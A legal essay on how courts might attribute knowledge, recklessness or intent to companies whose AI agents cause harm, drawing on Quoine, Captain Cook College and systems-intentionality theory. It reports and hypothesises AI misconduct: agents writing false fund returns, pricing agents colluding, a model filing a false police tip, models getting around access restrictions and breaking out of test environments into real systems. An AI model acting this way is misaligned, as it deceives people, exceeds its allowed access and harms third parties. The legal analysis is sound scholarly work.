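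The answer changes when the agent sends many messages. If each message independently has an 11% chance of containing a false claim, the chance that at least one of *n* messages contains one is 1 − 0.89ⁿ. That is about 50% for six messages and 99% for 40, which the agent sends in about six hours. By the end of the first day, C can be practically certain that the agent has sent somebody a false claim, but can't tell which message contained it.

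If a company is practically certain that its AI agent will send some false statements, that would be enough for an offence of knowingly running a service that sends false statements, but not for an offence of making a statement known to be false. Similarly, a company that digs a long tunnel may be practically certain that the work will injure someone, but few people would say that it knowingly injured the particular worker whom a falling rock later hit.

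Our reluctance to blame the tunnel company probably depends on the tunnel being worth digging and the company having taken sensible precautions. A court can consider both when judging recklessness, because it has to decide whether taking the risk was unreasonable. If a person needs two minutes to check a message against the fund's records, checking all 5,000 takes about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. Sending investors 550 false messages a month to save one salary is hard to justify.

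At an error rate of one in 100,000, the agent would send a false message about once every 20 months. C would still know about the risk, but taking it could well be reasonable, especially if the human sales team used to make more mistakes.

Being reckless about messages in general probably means being reckless about this one too, though C might object that the two are different. Suppose a manager signs 100 letters unread after his secretary warns him that about 11 contain errors. He knows that each letter might contain an error, and it would be strange to excuse him because he didn't know which ones did. But the warning covers only the kind of error the secretary mentioned. If one letter turned out to offer an official a bribe, the warning wouldn't show that he had foreseen it.

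### Section 89 and deceit

The Law Commission was more cautious when it applied section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 to the scenario behind the investor-messages example. It thought a prosecutor might struggle to show that a company knew about a false statement it had never checked. Recklessness could also be difficult to prove, because the company knew that its AI system was making statements but didn't know about any particular one. The company might also not have foreseen the risk or have thought it very unlikely. If the prosecutor could prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, nobody would be guilty, even though the false statements had induced people to invest.

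Its point about foresight is stronger than its point about particular statements, for the same reason that the manager's excuse fails. In the Law Commission's scenario, the system learned by itself that false statements won more agreements, and nobody had measured how often it made them. In the investor-messages example, A had measured the rate, and once C knows it, the case looks much more like ordinary recklessness.

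A measured error rate can also go out of date. If the agent keeps learning from signed agreements after launch, its error rate might rise from 2% in March to 11% in June. If C had read only the March results and did not suspect that the rate was rising, C would be aware of a much smaller risk than the one investors faced in June.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered a similar problem in the civil law of deceit. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes its view that a developer or user could be liable for a chatbot's false statement only if they "intended that the AI should produce the false output" or were reckless about whether the statement was true. They must also have intended someone to believe it. Slaughter and May describes the first requirement slightly differently, as sufficient knowledge of the representation's "parameters", or recklessness about its truth.

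On that version, a person could deceive an investor with a message that the person never read. If C told the agent to quote a return of at least 8% regardless of what the fund had earned, C would know enough about the 9% message before the agent wrote it, even without knowing the exact figure or who would receive it.

The Taskforce had good reason to look for a person with intent or recklessness. Deceit traditionally requires a false statement made without belief in its truth, and nobody believed the 9% message, because nobody had seen it. Applied literally, that definition could make every unread mistake by a chatbot a deceit. Recklessness in deceit means not caring whether a statement is true, so C would not be liable if C was honest but careless, but probably would be if C had calculated that the extra sales were worth 550 false messages a month.

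Both the offence and the civil wrong also require that someone made the statement. The Law Commission assumed that the company had. According to Enyo Law, no English case decides whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf, but the Taskforce thinks a company may be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. A deployer does this when it lets the agent write to investors in its name. A criminal court might still interpret "makes a statement" in section 89 more narrowly.

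### Ten bitcoins for one ether

The leading decision on whose state of mind counts when software makes a deal comes from Singapore. B2C2 used its own software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether for the software to use when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a normal price.

On 19 April 2017, Quoine's failure to update some of its systems caused most of the orders on the exchange to disappear. The exchange then automatically closed two customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback price of around 250 times the market rate. No human knew about the seven trades until they were over. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

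Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 had known this, which would make the trades void. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) held that what mattered was what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) agreed but also counted what he learned afterwards, up to the time of the contract. Otherwise, a programmer who learned about a mistake after writing the program could leave it running to profit from the mistake.

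The Court of Appeal also distinguished a type of event from an instance of it. It said programmers "are not expected to be prophets", so Boonen did not need to have foreseen these particular trades. The court asked whether he knew that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake" and meant to take advantage of that. B2C2 won because Boonen had included the price mainly to protect B2C2 and keep the software running, and he thought such trades unlikely.

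"Only ever" is a demanding standard. Knowledge of a type can replace knowledge of an instance only when every instance of that type is tainted, and 89% of the agent's messages contain no false claim. Elsewhere, the majority used looser wording, which would cover a programmer who foresaw that a mistake might happen and designed the program to exploit it. That wording would fit B quite well if B had rewarded persuasion because B expected lies to win more agreements.

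Lord Mance, dissenting, would have considered what any reasonable trader would have thought if they had known what was happening on the exchange. He thought the answer was obvious, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". His test is attractive for deciding whether a bargain should stand, but it would be a poor test of criminal guilt, because it judges people by what they would have known if they had been watching.

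### Why a trained model is different

The trial judge in *Quoine* limited his ruling to deterministic programs, which "do and only do what they have been programmed to do". He left open how courts should treat AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) argues that the programmer test may not suit machine learning, because a model learns from examples and its programmers can't fully predict how it will behave. A model may also have many programmers, a long development process and users whose input affects the result.

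Another difference is that a trained model may give different answers to the same input, a problem that *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses. The main difficulty, though, is that nobody chose the model's false message. Boonen chose the number 10 and could explain why, but no one at any of the three companies in version two chose the number 9. An engineer can often switch off most of the randomness, but the model may then write the same false message every time, still without anyone having chosen it.

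Part of the approach in *Quoine* still applies despite this difference. B chose the reward, somebody wrote the agent's instructions, and C kept the agent running. A court can find out what each of them expected, and whether any of them learned more before the agent wrote to the investor. That evidence may show that someone foresaw false claims, but it is much less likely to show that anyone knew about this particular claim. *Quoine* is therefore more useful for proving recklessness about a trained model than for proving knowledge.

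### What the logs contain

Many AI agents log what they do. The log for the 9% message might show that the agent looked up the fund's return, found 4%, and wrote 9% a second later. If a salesman's notebook showed the same thing, a jury would quickly conclude that he had lied. The agent's log contains both D's fact and the false statement, so a court doesn't need to combine them, but the log still doesn't show that any person knew.

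The commentary to the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them, and the collective knowledge doctrine covers what employees learn, so neither supports the claim that a company knew of an act because its AI agent did. In England, an unread log does no more to show that the company knew than C's unopened report does. The theory of "systems intentionality", which looks for a company's state of mind in the systems it designs and runs, could give the log more weight.

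A prosecutor might still cite *Riss*, where a clerk was supposed to check the logs, but an AI company may have far too many logs for a clerk to check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched that many transcripts when it investigated cases in which its models had reached the open internet. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read them all.

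That figure is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic's staff must have known what was in the transcripts. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they were negligent in not looking sooner, since software can search the transcripts. The company gains actual knowledge when a person reads a search result. That knowledge counts towards anything the company does afterwards, such as leaving the agent running or failing to correct a false message. It can't make an earlier act a knowing one, just as Boonen's email the next morning couldn't show what he had known during the trades.

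### Innocent hands without a person

English law treated the false entry that an innocent clerk made for Butt as Butt's own. This idea extends quite easily to software. If C tells an AI agent to send investors a false figure, C has used the agent much as a forger uses a printer. A court may not even need the doctrine of innocent agency, because there is no other person's act to attribute to C.

The doctrine doesn't help with the 9% message, because neither C nor anyone else had a guilty mind.

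Some instructions fall between these cases because they leave the method to the agent. Suppose C tells the agent to win 200 agreements by Friday "whatever it takes". C has chosen the goal but hasn't asked for lies. The 11% rate might help persuade an English jury that C realised false statements were virtually certain, and so intended them. But even if C intended the agent to send some false statements, C didn't necessarily know that this message was false, so a prosecutor would probably do better to rely on recklessness.

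### Twelve sub-agents and a calendar

Some agents divide a task among other agents, often called sub-agents. Suppose a publisher's marketing manager asks an agent to produce a calendar of travel photographs. The agent starts twelve sub-agents, one for each month. The July sub-agent copies a picture from a photographer's website, and its log records the site's notice forbidding commercial use. The sub-agent passes the picture to the main agent without the notice. The manager approves the calendar, and the photographer complains two weeks later.

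The English offence of selling an infringing copy in the course of business, under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, might plausibly apply here. The seller must know, or have reason to believe, that the copy is infringing. On Monday, the manager knew only that the agent would have to find some photographs. On Friday, she had seen the picture but not the notice, which no human had read.

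She may still be liable under the "reason to believe" test, which depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from the facts she knew. If she noticed that the agent had obtained twelve professional photographs without spending anything on licences, she had good reason to ask where they came from. If she keeps selling the calendar after receiving a convincing complaint, she has actual knowledge. A US prosecutor would have to prove that she infringed wilfully, so the sales before the complaint would be difficult to prosecute.

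This task reproduces the problem of divided knowledge inside a single piece of software. The July sub-agent had the notice and the main agent had the plan to sell, but neither is an employee whose knowledge a court could combine with the other's. Under Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" framework, the way such a system operates would instead be evidence about the people behind it.

The photographer can avoid most of these questions by suing the publisher. In English civil law, copying a protected work without permission is generally an infringement regardless of what the copier knew. *Cox* wouldn't help the publisher much either, because that case concerned a company whose customers infringed copyright, not one that published the copies itself.

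### Two hotels

The Law Commission also imagines AI agents from competing companies colluding on price without the companies' knowledge. Suppose two competing hotels, both charging £100 a room, each tell a pricing agent to maximise revenue. The agents exchange messages and agree on a minimum of £140. Unlike the landlords in the RealPage litigation, the hotels do not share a supplier, and their managers wanted only a profitable price.

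Suppose the AI agents of two competing hotels agree by message one night to raise their prices. Both hotels' logs contain the messages. The next morning, each manager sees that the price has risen and guests are still booking, but neither knows why. The UK's cartel offence, in the Enterprise Act 2002, applies to an individual who agrees with someone else that competing businesses will fix prices. No person has agreed with any other person, so neither manager has committed the offence.

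Suppose one manager reads the log in the sixth week and leaves the agent running because revenue is up. She knows about the arrangement but her rival doesn't, so it is hard to say that they have agreed to anything. If she phones him and they decide to leave both agents running, a prosecutor can rely on an ordinary agreement between two people and no longer needs a theory about AI.

The hotels may be liable more readily under civil competition law. The majority in *Quoine* accepted that software can form a contract without the parties' knowledge, and relied on an English case in which insurers were bound by policies their software had issued. By the same reasoning, a court might decide that the two agents made an anticompetitive agreement on the hotels' behalf. The UK competition authority can impose a fine if the infringement was intentional or negligent.

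*Eturas* (2016) gives some support to the other side. A shared booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts, and the EU's highest court held that sending the message was not enough by itself to prove that the agencies knew about the cap. A message between two pricing agents in a log that nobody opened is even weaker evidence of what the hotel managers knew.

### A tip about a murder

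On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It filled out a form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

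Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. The offence requires knowledge, so recklessness isn't enough. The people who set up the task knew that the model would act on webpages, but because the pages were selected at random, they might not have known which ones. The model's records and the website's showed that it had chosen a page about murders and sent the form. Unless someone was watching or had foreseen this, nobody had the required knowledge on 18 July.

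The difference between a rate and an instance is much smaller here than in the investor-messages example. Messages to investors are usually accurate, so C would have to read one to know whether it was false. But the model had no information about any murder, so every tip it sent would be false. An engineer who knew that it was about to send a tip would not need to read it to know it was false. This comes close to the "only ever" standard in *Quoine*.

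The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude got around restrictions on access to data, some of them involving government websites. Anthropic judged their effects to be minimal and, as Fortune reported, said that most of them involved Claude working around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task.

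### Outside the test environment

Other incidents in 2026 were more serious. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had left a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person had directly instructed it to do so, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

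The most obvious offence is unauthorised access to a computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. Staff who run a cybersecurity test intend the model to break into a system, but they expect that system to be a practice target. They are like a manager who tells a locksmith to open a door that the manager honestly believes belongs to the company.

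A misunderstanding like this one can leave each of two companies with only some of the important facts. Suppose the developer's engineer knows that the model will attack whatever it can reach but thinks it can't reach the internet. The partner's engineer knows about the internet connection but thinks the model has instructions to stay away from real systems. Together they knew enough to predict that the model would break into a stranger's computer, but they work for different employers, and neither intended the break-in.

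In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Recklessness is also a legal term, but here it describes a model's behaviour, not what any person foresaw, so a prosecutor couldn't attribute it to Anthropic as a state of mind. But anyone at the company who read the assessment now knows that its models can behave this way.

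The model sent the false tip twelve days before Anthropic's first disclosure about the cybersecurity tests, so the disclosure can't show what its staff had foreseen at the time. An employee who ran a similar test in November without checking the internet connection would be in a much worse position. Like the union's grievance in *T.I.M.E.-D.C.*, an earlier incident can put a company on notice that the same type of event may happen again. The earlier incident would be good evidence of recklessness, although recklessness about access alone is not enough to prove either of these computer offences.

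Even if only one run in a million ended with a model breaking into somebody else's system, 481 million runs would produce about 481 break-ins. Staff who knew that rate could be practically certain that more break-ins would happen, and still be right to think that any particular run would almost certainly be harmless.

### California's AB 316

California has largely ruled out the defence, in civil cases, that the AI system and not the company was responsible for incidents like these. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by asserting that the system autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The law therefore covers developers, fine-tuners and deployers.

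Under AB 316, the deployer can't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but an investor who sues for fraud still has to prove that someone knew the 9% figure was false or was reckless about it. The deployer can respond by showing that no employee had that state of mind. If the investor sues for negligence instead, the deployer will have to explain why nobody checked the messages.

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do, which resembles the defence that AB 316 removed. Courts will have to distinguish arguments about what people could have foreseen from arguments that the agent acted by itself.

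An example from the Law Commission suggests that the foreseeability argument will often fail, at least in English negligence law. A thoroughly tested household robot injures an infant, and nobody can discover why. The manufacturer need not have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen, because a small foreseeable risk that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child can be enough. The manufacturer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care. That defence would be difficult for C's employer in the investor-messages example, because its agent wrote to investors 5,000 times a month and nobody read the messages.

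## Finding fault in the organisation instead of in a person

A negligence claim against C's employer can succeed even if nobody there knew about the 9% message. Under a few criminal and regulatory rules, liability likewise depends on how an organisation operates instead of on finding one guilty employee. Some of these rules, and several academic proposals, still classify the organisation's fault as knowledge or intent. Others punish bad management or a failure to prevent somebody else's crime, regardless of state of mind.

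### A college drops two checks

In 2015, an Australian company called Captain Cook College was selling online diplomas for up to $20,000. The government paid the fee, and the student owed it back plus 20%. Students took on the debt for each unit if they were still enrolled on its "census date", two weeks into the unit.

The college relied on outside recruiters, who earned commission once a student passed a census date. It knew that the recruiters signed up many people who didn't understand the debt or couldn't do the course, and it had two checks against this. Staff phoned each applicant, usually 48 hours after the application, when the recruiter was no longer there, and they withdrew students who never went online and didn't answer calls.

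The recruiters disliked this process and started taking students to other colleges. On 7 September 2015, the college began letting recruiters make the phone call themselves while still with the student, and it stopped withdrawing students who had stopped responding. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) sets out the results.

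| | Ten months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those with no login | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of those that did not complete the course | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Fees claimed and kept | $7.4 million | $54.2 million |

By these figures, only about 18 of the 6,032 later enrolments led to a completed course.

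The consumer regulator sued under a statute that bans unconscionable conduct in trade. The ban expressly covers a "system of conduct", whether or not anyone can identify a particular victim. Breaking the ban leads to a civil penalty, not a conviction.

All seven judges ruled against the college, but they wrote six sets of reasons. According to *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the summary that the High Court of Australia issued with its judgment, they held that the college's system was unconscionable. They also held that Blake Wills, an executive who ran the college for part of the period, was liable because he knew the essential facts and took part. His knowledge and conduct made the parent company liable too.

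The college had argued that removing a check only increases the risk of misconduct, and that this is not unconscionable unless the company intends the misconduct to happen. In their joint reasons, Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot accepted that wanting recruiters to misbehave differs from wanting to make money while they do. But they concluded that the company did not have to intend the misconduct, because the statute lets a court consider whatever was reasonably foreseeable. Their reasoning therefore does not depend on a new theory of how a company intends something.

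Justice Gordon did adopt such a theory. She wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems", in a passage reproduced in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*, Hearsay's set of extracts for barristers. She inferred the college's intention from how it had dismantled controls that it knew protected students.

Justice Edelman reached a similar conclusion through what he called systems liability. Courts normally look for a person whose intention counts as the company's. He thought they could also find intention directly in a system built with the authority of the company's senior people, even if automated processes carry it out. But he insisted that foreseeing a result is only evidence of intending it. A person intends a result by choosing it as an end or as a means. Someone who flies to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to go to Manchester,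 even if they don't want to be there. In Edelman's view, the college had likewise chosen its recruiters' misconduct as a means of making money, even if it disliked that misconduct.

Whether this theory has majority support depends on how one reads Justices Steward and Beech-Jones. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts both as supporting Gordon's approach, which, with Edelman, would make a majority of four judges out of seven. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, calls their endorsement only "arguable", even though the theory is her own. Her caution seems right, because in one of the two passages she cites from Steward, he adopts Gordon's account of what "unconscionable" means, which doesn't commit him to Gordon's account of corporate intention.

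The case is also a weak test of the theory for the same reason that *Bank of New England* is a weak test of collective knowledge. Wills and key people at the college knew about the misconduct and the unsuitable enrolments, so nobody needed to find that knowledge in a system.

### Cakes and pancakes

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company shows what it knows and intends through the systems, policies and practices it actually uses, even if these differ from its official handbook. She calls this theory systems intentionality.

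Her usual example is a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe evidently means to bake a cake, and must know the main steps. It doesn't matter whether they beat the eggs by hand, use a machine or get help from a carer who secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook ends up with pancakes, an observer would assume they meant to make pancakes, but the cook can reply that the pancakes were a mistake, perhaps because the food processor broke. That explanation becomes much less believable if the cook makes pancakes every day and never changes the recipe.

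Bant applies the same reasoning to companies. A claimant would have to prove that the company adopted a system and show what that system, viewed as a whole and over time, was designed to do. The company is then taken to know the features the system needs to work. It can defend itself by proving that something went wrong. Correcting the problem quickly would be good evidence of a mistake, while a long record of ignored complaints would suggest that the company was content with the results.

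A court can read automated systems in the same way, by examining their default settings and the limits the company set for them instead of looking for a programmer with a guilty intention. Bant attributes the intention to the company that uses the software, not to the software itself.

Her best evidence comes from *Cornerstone Investment* (2018), a Federal Court case about another college in the same loan scheme, trading as Empower. Empower aimed its courses at disadvantaged communities, paid for laptops and gift vouchers, and sent out recruiters on commission with almost no training. Justice Gleeson found that its system reflected "callous indifference" to consumer protection, although the regulator did not allege that any officer knew of a specific instance of misconduct by a specific recruiter. The officers still knew about the broad features of the system, so the case doesn't cover an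 AI agent whose behaviour surprised everyone.

Systems intentionality can extend to other firms more easily than collective knowledge can. Empower's recruiters were separate businesses, some of which hired their own subcontractors. A court could treat their work as part of Empower's system without attributing every recruiter's thoughts to Empower. Bant notes that the company must have enough control over outsiders for their role, but doesn't need to own shares in them or approve each act.

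Bant and Edelman disagree about who has to adopt the system. Edelman requires someone with senior authority to adopt it, which might let a company escape liability for a bad habit that developed among junior staff. Bant would include such habits if the company tolerated them in practice. Her version covers more misconduct but gives a company less warning about which of its employees' habits a court will treat as its own intentions.

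English courts have not adopted either version. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, report that the Law Commission did not recommend the theory in 2022 but thought it might suit particular offences in future. Cheong argues that English courts have already moved towards it in cases about parent companies. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal held a parent liable to a subsidiary's employee who had developed asbestosis, partly because the parent knew more about the dangers of asbestos. But that was a negligence case, so it offers limited support for finding knowledge or intent in a system. It may be more useful against an AI developer that has access to much better test results than the firm relying on its advice.

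### Corporate culture in the Criminal Code

Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 already lets prosecutors rely on a company's culture to prove fault. Where an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors must show that the company authorised or permitted the offence. They can do this by proving that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

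The Code defines culture broadly, as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either across the company or in the part where the offence happened. An unwritten understanding that engineers skip safety tests before a big launch could qualify. A court may also consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected a senior manager to approve of it.

A company can escape liability for a senior manager's offence by proving that it took proper care to prevent the offence. That defence doesn't apply to the two culture provisions, so the company would instead dispute the evidence about its culture, for instance by showing that it dismissed people who broke the rule. The Code covers acts by a company's agents as well as its employees, which can include some contractors, but the prosecutor still has to prove something about the culture of the company on trial.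 An AI agent is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense, so a court would also have to decide whether its act was the company's own.

Bant and Faugno concede that prosecutors have made little use of these provisions. The concept of corporate culture was ambiguous, and nobody had authoritatively explained how a bad culture could establish a specific state of mind. Widespread corner-cutting, for example, doesn't prove that a company knew a particular statement was false. The Law Commission rejected the model for England. Bant and Faugno reply that culture has worked well as a standard for governance and licensing, where a regulator can assess whether a company is fit to hold a licence without linking its culture to a particular offence.

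### What it would cost to know

Diamantis would keep knowledge as the test but change what it means for a company. In his account, a company has information if its employees hold the pieces, but knowledge requires more. Whether the company counts as knowing would depend on how much effort it would take to manage the information and how obvious the conclusion is, judged by what similar companies would do with the same facts.

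Both factors are matters of degree. In *Steere*, comparing the receipts with the drivers' logs was cheap and any competent haulier could have done it, so the company would probably count as knowing. A pattern that specialists could find only after a year of statistical work would remain information rather than knowledge. A prosecutor would need evidence of industry practice and of the cost of connecting the facts. The company could answer that the work was too expensive, or that its competitors would have missed the pattern too.

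Under the effort factor, companies would legally know more as searching becomes easier. An AI company that can search its logs with software in an afternoon would find it harder to claim that their contents were mere information rather than knowledge. This seems sensible, although it would also mean that buying a better search tool increases a company's legal knowledge before anyone uses the tool.

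Judging obviousness by what other companies do is riskier, because if no company in an industry tests fine-tuned models for truthfulness, each can cite the others in its defence. Captain Cook College tried a similar argument about its withdrawal policy. According to the High Court of Australia, the trial judge replied that widespread "rorting" (Australian slang for cheating a system) does not make anybody's rorting acceptable.

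*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* proposes a different test, based on management cybernetics. Stafford Beer founded this field, which studies how large organisations regulate themselves. Cyberneticians treat each part of an organisation as a black box and look only at its inputs and outputs. In Beer's model, System 1 deals with the outside world, and System 2 applies day-to-day rules to System 1.

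System 2 can't process everything that happens, so its designers have to throw some information away. A thermostat, for example, reduces every possible temperature to "too hot" or "too cold". Elliott argues that a jury should hear about collective knowledge when a company has thrown away information it needed to obey the law. The prosecutor would use facts known to different employees to show that the company had the information but had built a control system too crude to use it.

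The company's defence would be that its controls were adequate and somebody failed to follow them. This defence would protect the tax preparer whose knowledgeable employee was off sick, as long as staff usually reported such problems. The test works best when a law specifies what a company must look for. For a general crime such as fraud, Elliott suggests looking at good practice in the industry, how often the same kind of crime got past the company's controls, and how easily the company could have changed them to catch it.

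His diagnosis of *Bank of New England* is less convincing. He says the bank's rules recognised only single transactions above $10,000, but there was evidence that the bank had sent branch staff a memo about multiple transactions, which they may have ignored. A court would have to decide whether the bank had a badly designed System 2 or a well-designed one that people disobeyed, and the theory gives little help with that.

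The investor-messages example fits the cybernetic account better. The agent is part of System 1, and signed agreements are the only measure of success. A control system that counts signatures and discards all information about whether the messages are true can't detect false ones. But neither Elliott's test nor Diamantis's extends naturally to information held by a different company. Both assume that the defendant already holds all the pieces of information, and in version two the deployer never receives A's.

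### Deaths and collective negligence

Corporate manslaughter does not require proof of knowledge. Parliament passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 after the difficulties of prosecuting companies over the deaths at Zeebrugge and Southall. A prosecutor must prove that the way an organisation managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect of the organisation.

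The way senior management ran those activities must be a substantial element of the breach. The prosecutor doesn't have to find one manager who was guilty of manslaughter, so the faults can lie in several managers' decisions. The jury must consider any breach of health and safety law, and may consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged or tolerated it. Good procedures are not a special defence, but they are evidence that the company didn't fall far below the standard.

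In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical became the first company convicted under the Act, after a trial pit collapsed and killed a young geologist. The company was so small that it could probably have been convicted under the identification doctrine too, which made the case a poor demonstration of what the Act had changed.

The Act can apply to several companies in an AI supply chain, but a jury has to judge each one separately. If a diagnostic system missed a cancer and the patient died, a hospital that ignored repeated warnings might be guilty, and so might a supplier that never tested the system on real scans. The prosecutor would have to prove a duty, a gross breach and a causal link for each. The Act applies only when someone has died, so it can't be used against false messages to investors that cause no death.

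In 2022, the Law Commission took a broader view and thought that an organisation could be collectively negligent even where no individual was. This makes sense because a company can have duties that no single employee has. Suppose the testing team and the training team each reasonably assume that the other will check a model for dishonesty. Neither team is careless, but the company should have made somebody responsible for the check. The Commission's view doesn't bind any court, and it is hard to reconcile with the Southall decision, where the Court of Appeal insisted on a guilty individual even for gross negligence.

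Australia's Criminal Code explicitly allows a court to find a company negligent by viewing its conduct as a whole, adding together what any number of its employees, agents or officers did. The evidence can include a failure to provide adequate systems for conveying relevant information to the relevant people "in the body corporate". That is almost exactly the problem in version one, where A's results never reached B or C. But the quoted words exclude much of the problem in version two, where the relevant people work for other companies.

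### Failing to prevent fraud

The UK offence of failure to prevent fraud has applied to large organisations since 1 September 2025. A prosecutor must prove that a person associated with the organisation committed a listed fraud, intending to benefit the organisation or someone to whom the associate provides services on its behalf. Management need not have known about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

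An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. A ten-person firm that fine-tunes models would normally be exempt, but its customer might be large enough to be covered.

Associated persons are employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services "for or on behalf of" the organisation, which can include an AI vendor. The government's guidance distinguishes them from people who provide services *to* the organisation, such as an external lawyer or engineer. A vendor that writes to investors in a fund's name is likely to be associated with the fund, while one that sells the fund access to a general-purpose model is probably not.

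The Act requires courts to consider all the circumstances, so the contract's wording alone would not determine whether a vendor is an associated person. A vendor that starts by selling software may become one if it later takes over the customer's sales campaign.

An AI agent can't be an associated person, because it isn't a legal person and can't commit fraud. If a model outputs a made-up return for a fund and no human was dishonest, there was no fraud for the deployer to prevent. To convict a company of failing to prevent fraud, prosecutors therefore don't have to prove what the company knew, but they still have to prove that at least one person committed fraud.

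Bant and Faugno object that such offences treat every failure as something close to negligence. A company that forgot to install a check commits the same offence as one that removed it to make more money. They argue that the absence of precautions can be evidence of what a company wanted. A judge could take the difference into account when setting the fine, but the conviction would not record it.

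### Is bad design really intent?

Critics can turn that objection around and argue that if a company with poor controls counts as intending the harm, the law is punishing carelessness but labelling it as something worse. The D.C. Circuit made a similar complaint about pooled knowledge in *SAIC*. Someone who knows a fact has faced it and acted anyway. A company that could easily have learned the fact has done something wrong, but perhaps it did not act knowingly.

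Edelman's best answer, which appears in Hearsay's extracts, is that groups can produce results no member chose, and that people in groups defer to policies and to each other instead of using their own judgment. A rule that looks only for individual guilt will therefore miss some real organisational wrongdoing. This is a good reason to hold the organisation responsible, but a weaker reason to use the word "knowledge", since a legislature could describe the wrong accurately without referring to knowledge, by creating an offence of running a dangerous system.

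*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) favours that more direct approach for AI developers, proposing corporate governance rules and strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. These offences would require no guilty mind, so they wouldn't distort the meaning of knowledge, but courts could convict a company that did everything reasonable. A defence for companies that took proper care would make the offences fairer, but also very similar to failure-to-prevent offences.

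Vagueness is a problem for several of these routes. Edelman repeated a complaint that "unconscionable" is about as helpful to a judge as "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. "Culture" is nearly as vague. Gordon's list of evidence is more concrete: staff scripts, pay and promotion rules, complaint procedures, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. A company can check all of these before anyone sues it, but it can't be sure how a court will weigh them.

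The hardest objection concerns design mistakes. Under Bant's theory, leaving out a step can count as an "active design choice" unless the company proves otherwise. That may be fair in a civil case about a college that deleted two working safeguards. But in a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and shifting that burden because a system produced bad results would be a big change.

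The trial judge in the Captain Cook case distinguished a bad motive from a bad design. The High Court of Australia quotes his remark that the situation would have been "quite different" if the college had tried to protect students but misjudged how to do it. Bant's theory can accommodate this distinction, because a company that responds quickly to harm shows that it didn't want the harm. But a company may have no chance to respond before the first serious loss.

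Trained models make mistakes of this kind more likely. People at the college chose every step of the enrolment process, but people at an AI company choose only things like the reward, the tests and the checks. A court should therefore be more willing to infer intention from those choices than from a single false message.

### Two routes through the investor messages

Systems intentionality helps the claimant most in version one. Somebody at the company chose or accepted the reward and the lack of a truthfulness test or review, so the company can hardly deny knowing about them. Its system, like Empower's, shows indifference to the people it affects, and a court that accepted the theory could quite easily call it reckless.

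Intent to deceive would need more evidence, because the agent can win agreements honestly and usually does not make false claims. The logs might supply that evidence. One entry in which the agent finds a return of 4% and writes 9% looks like a malfunction, but hundreds of similar entries, with sales rising and nobody changing the reward, start to suggest that the organisation intends the deception.

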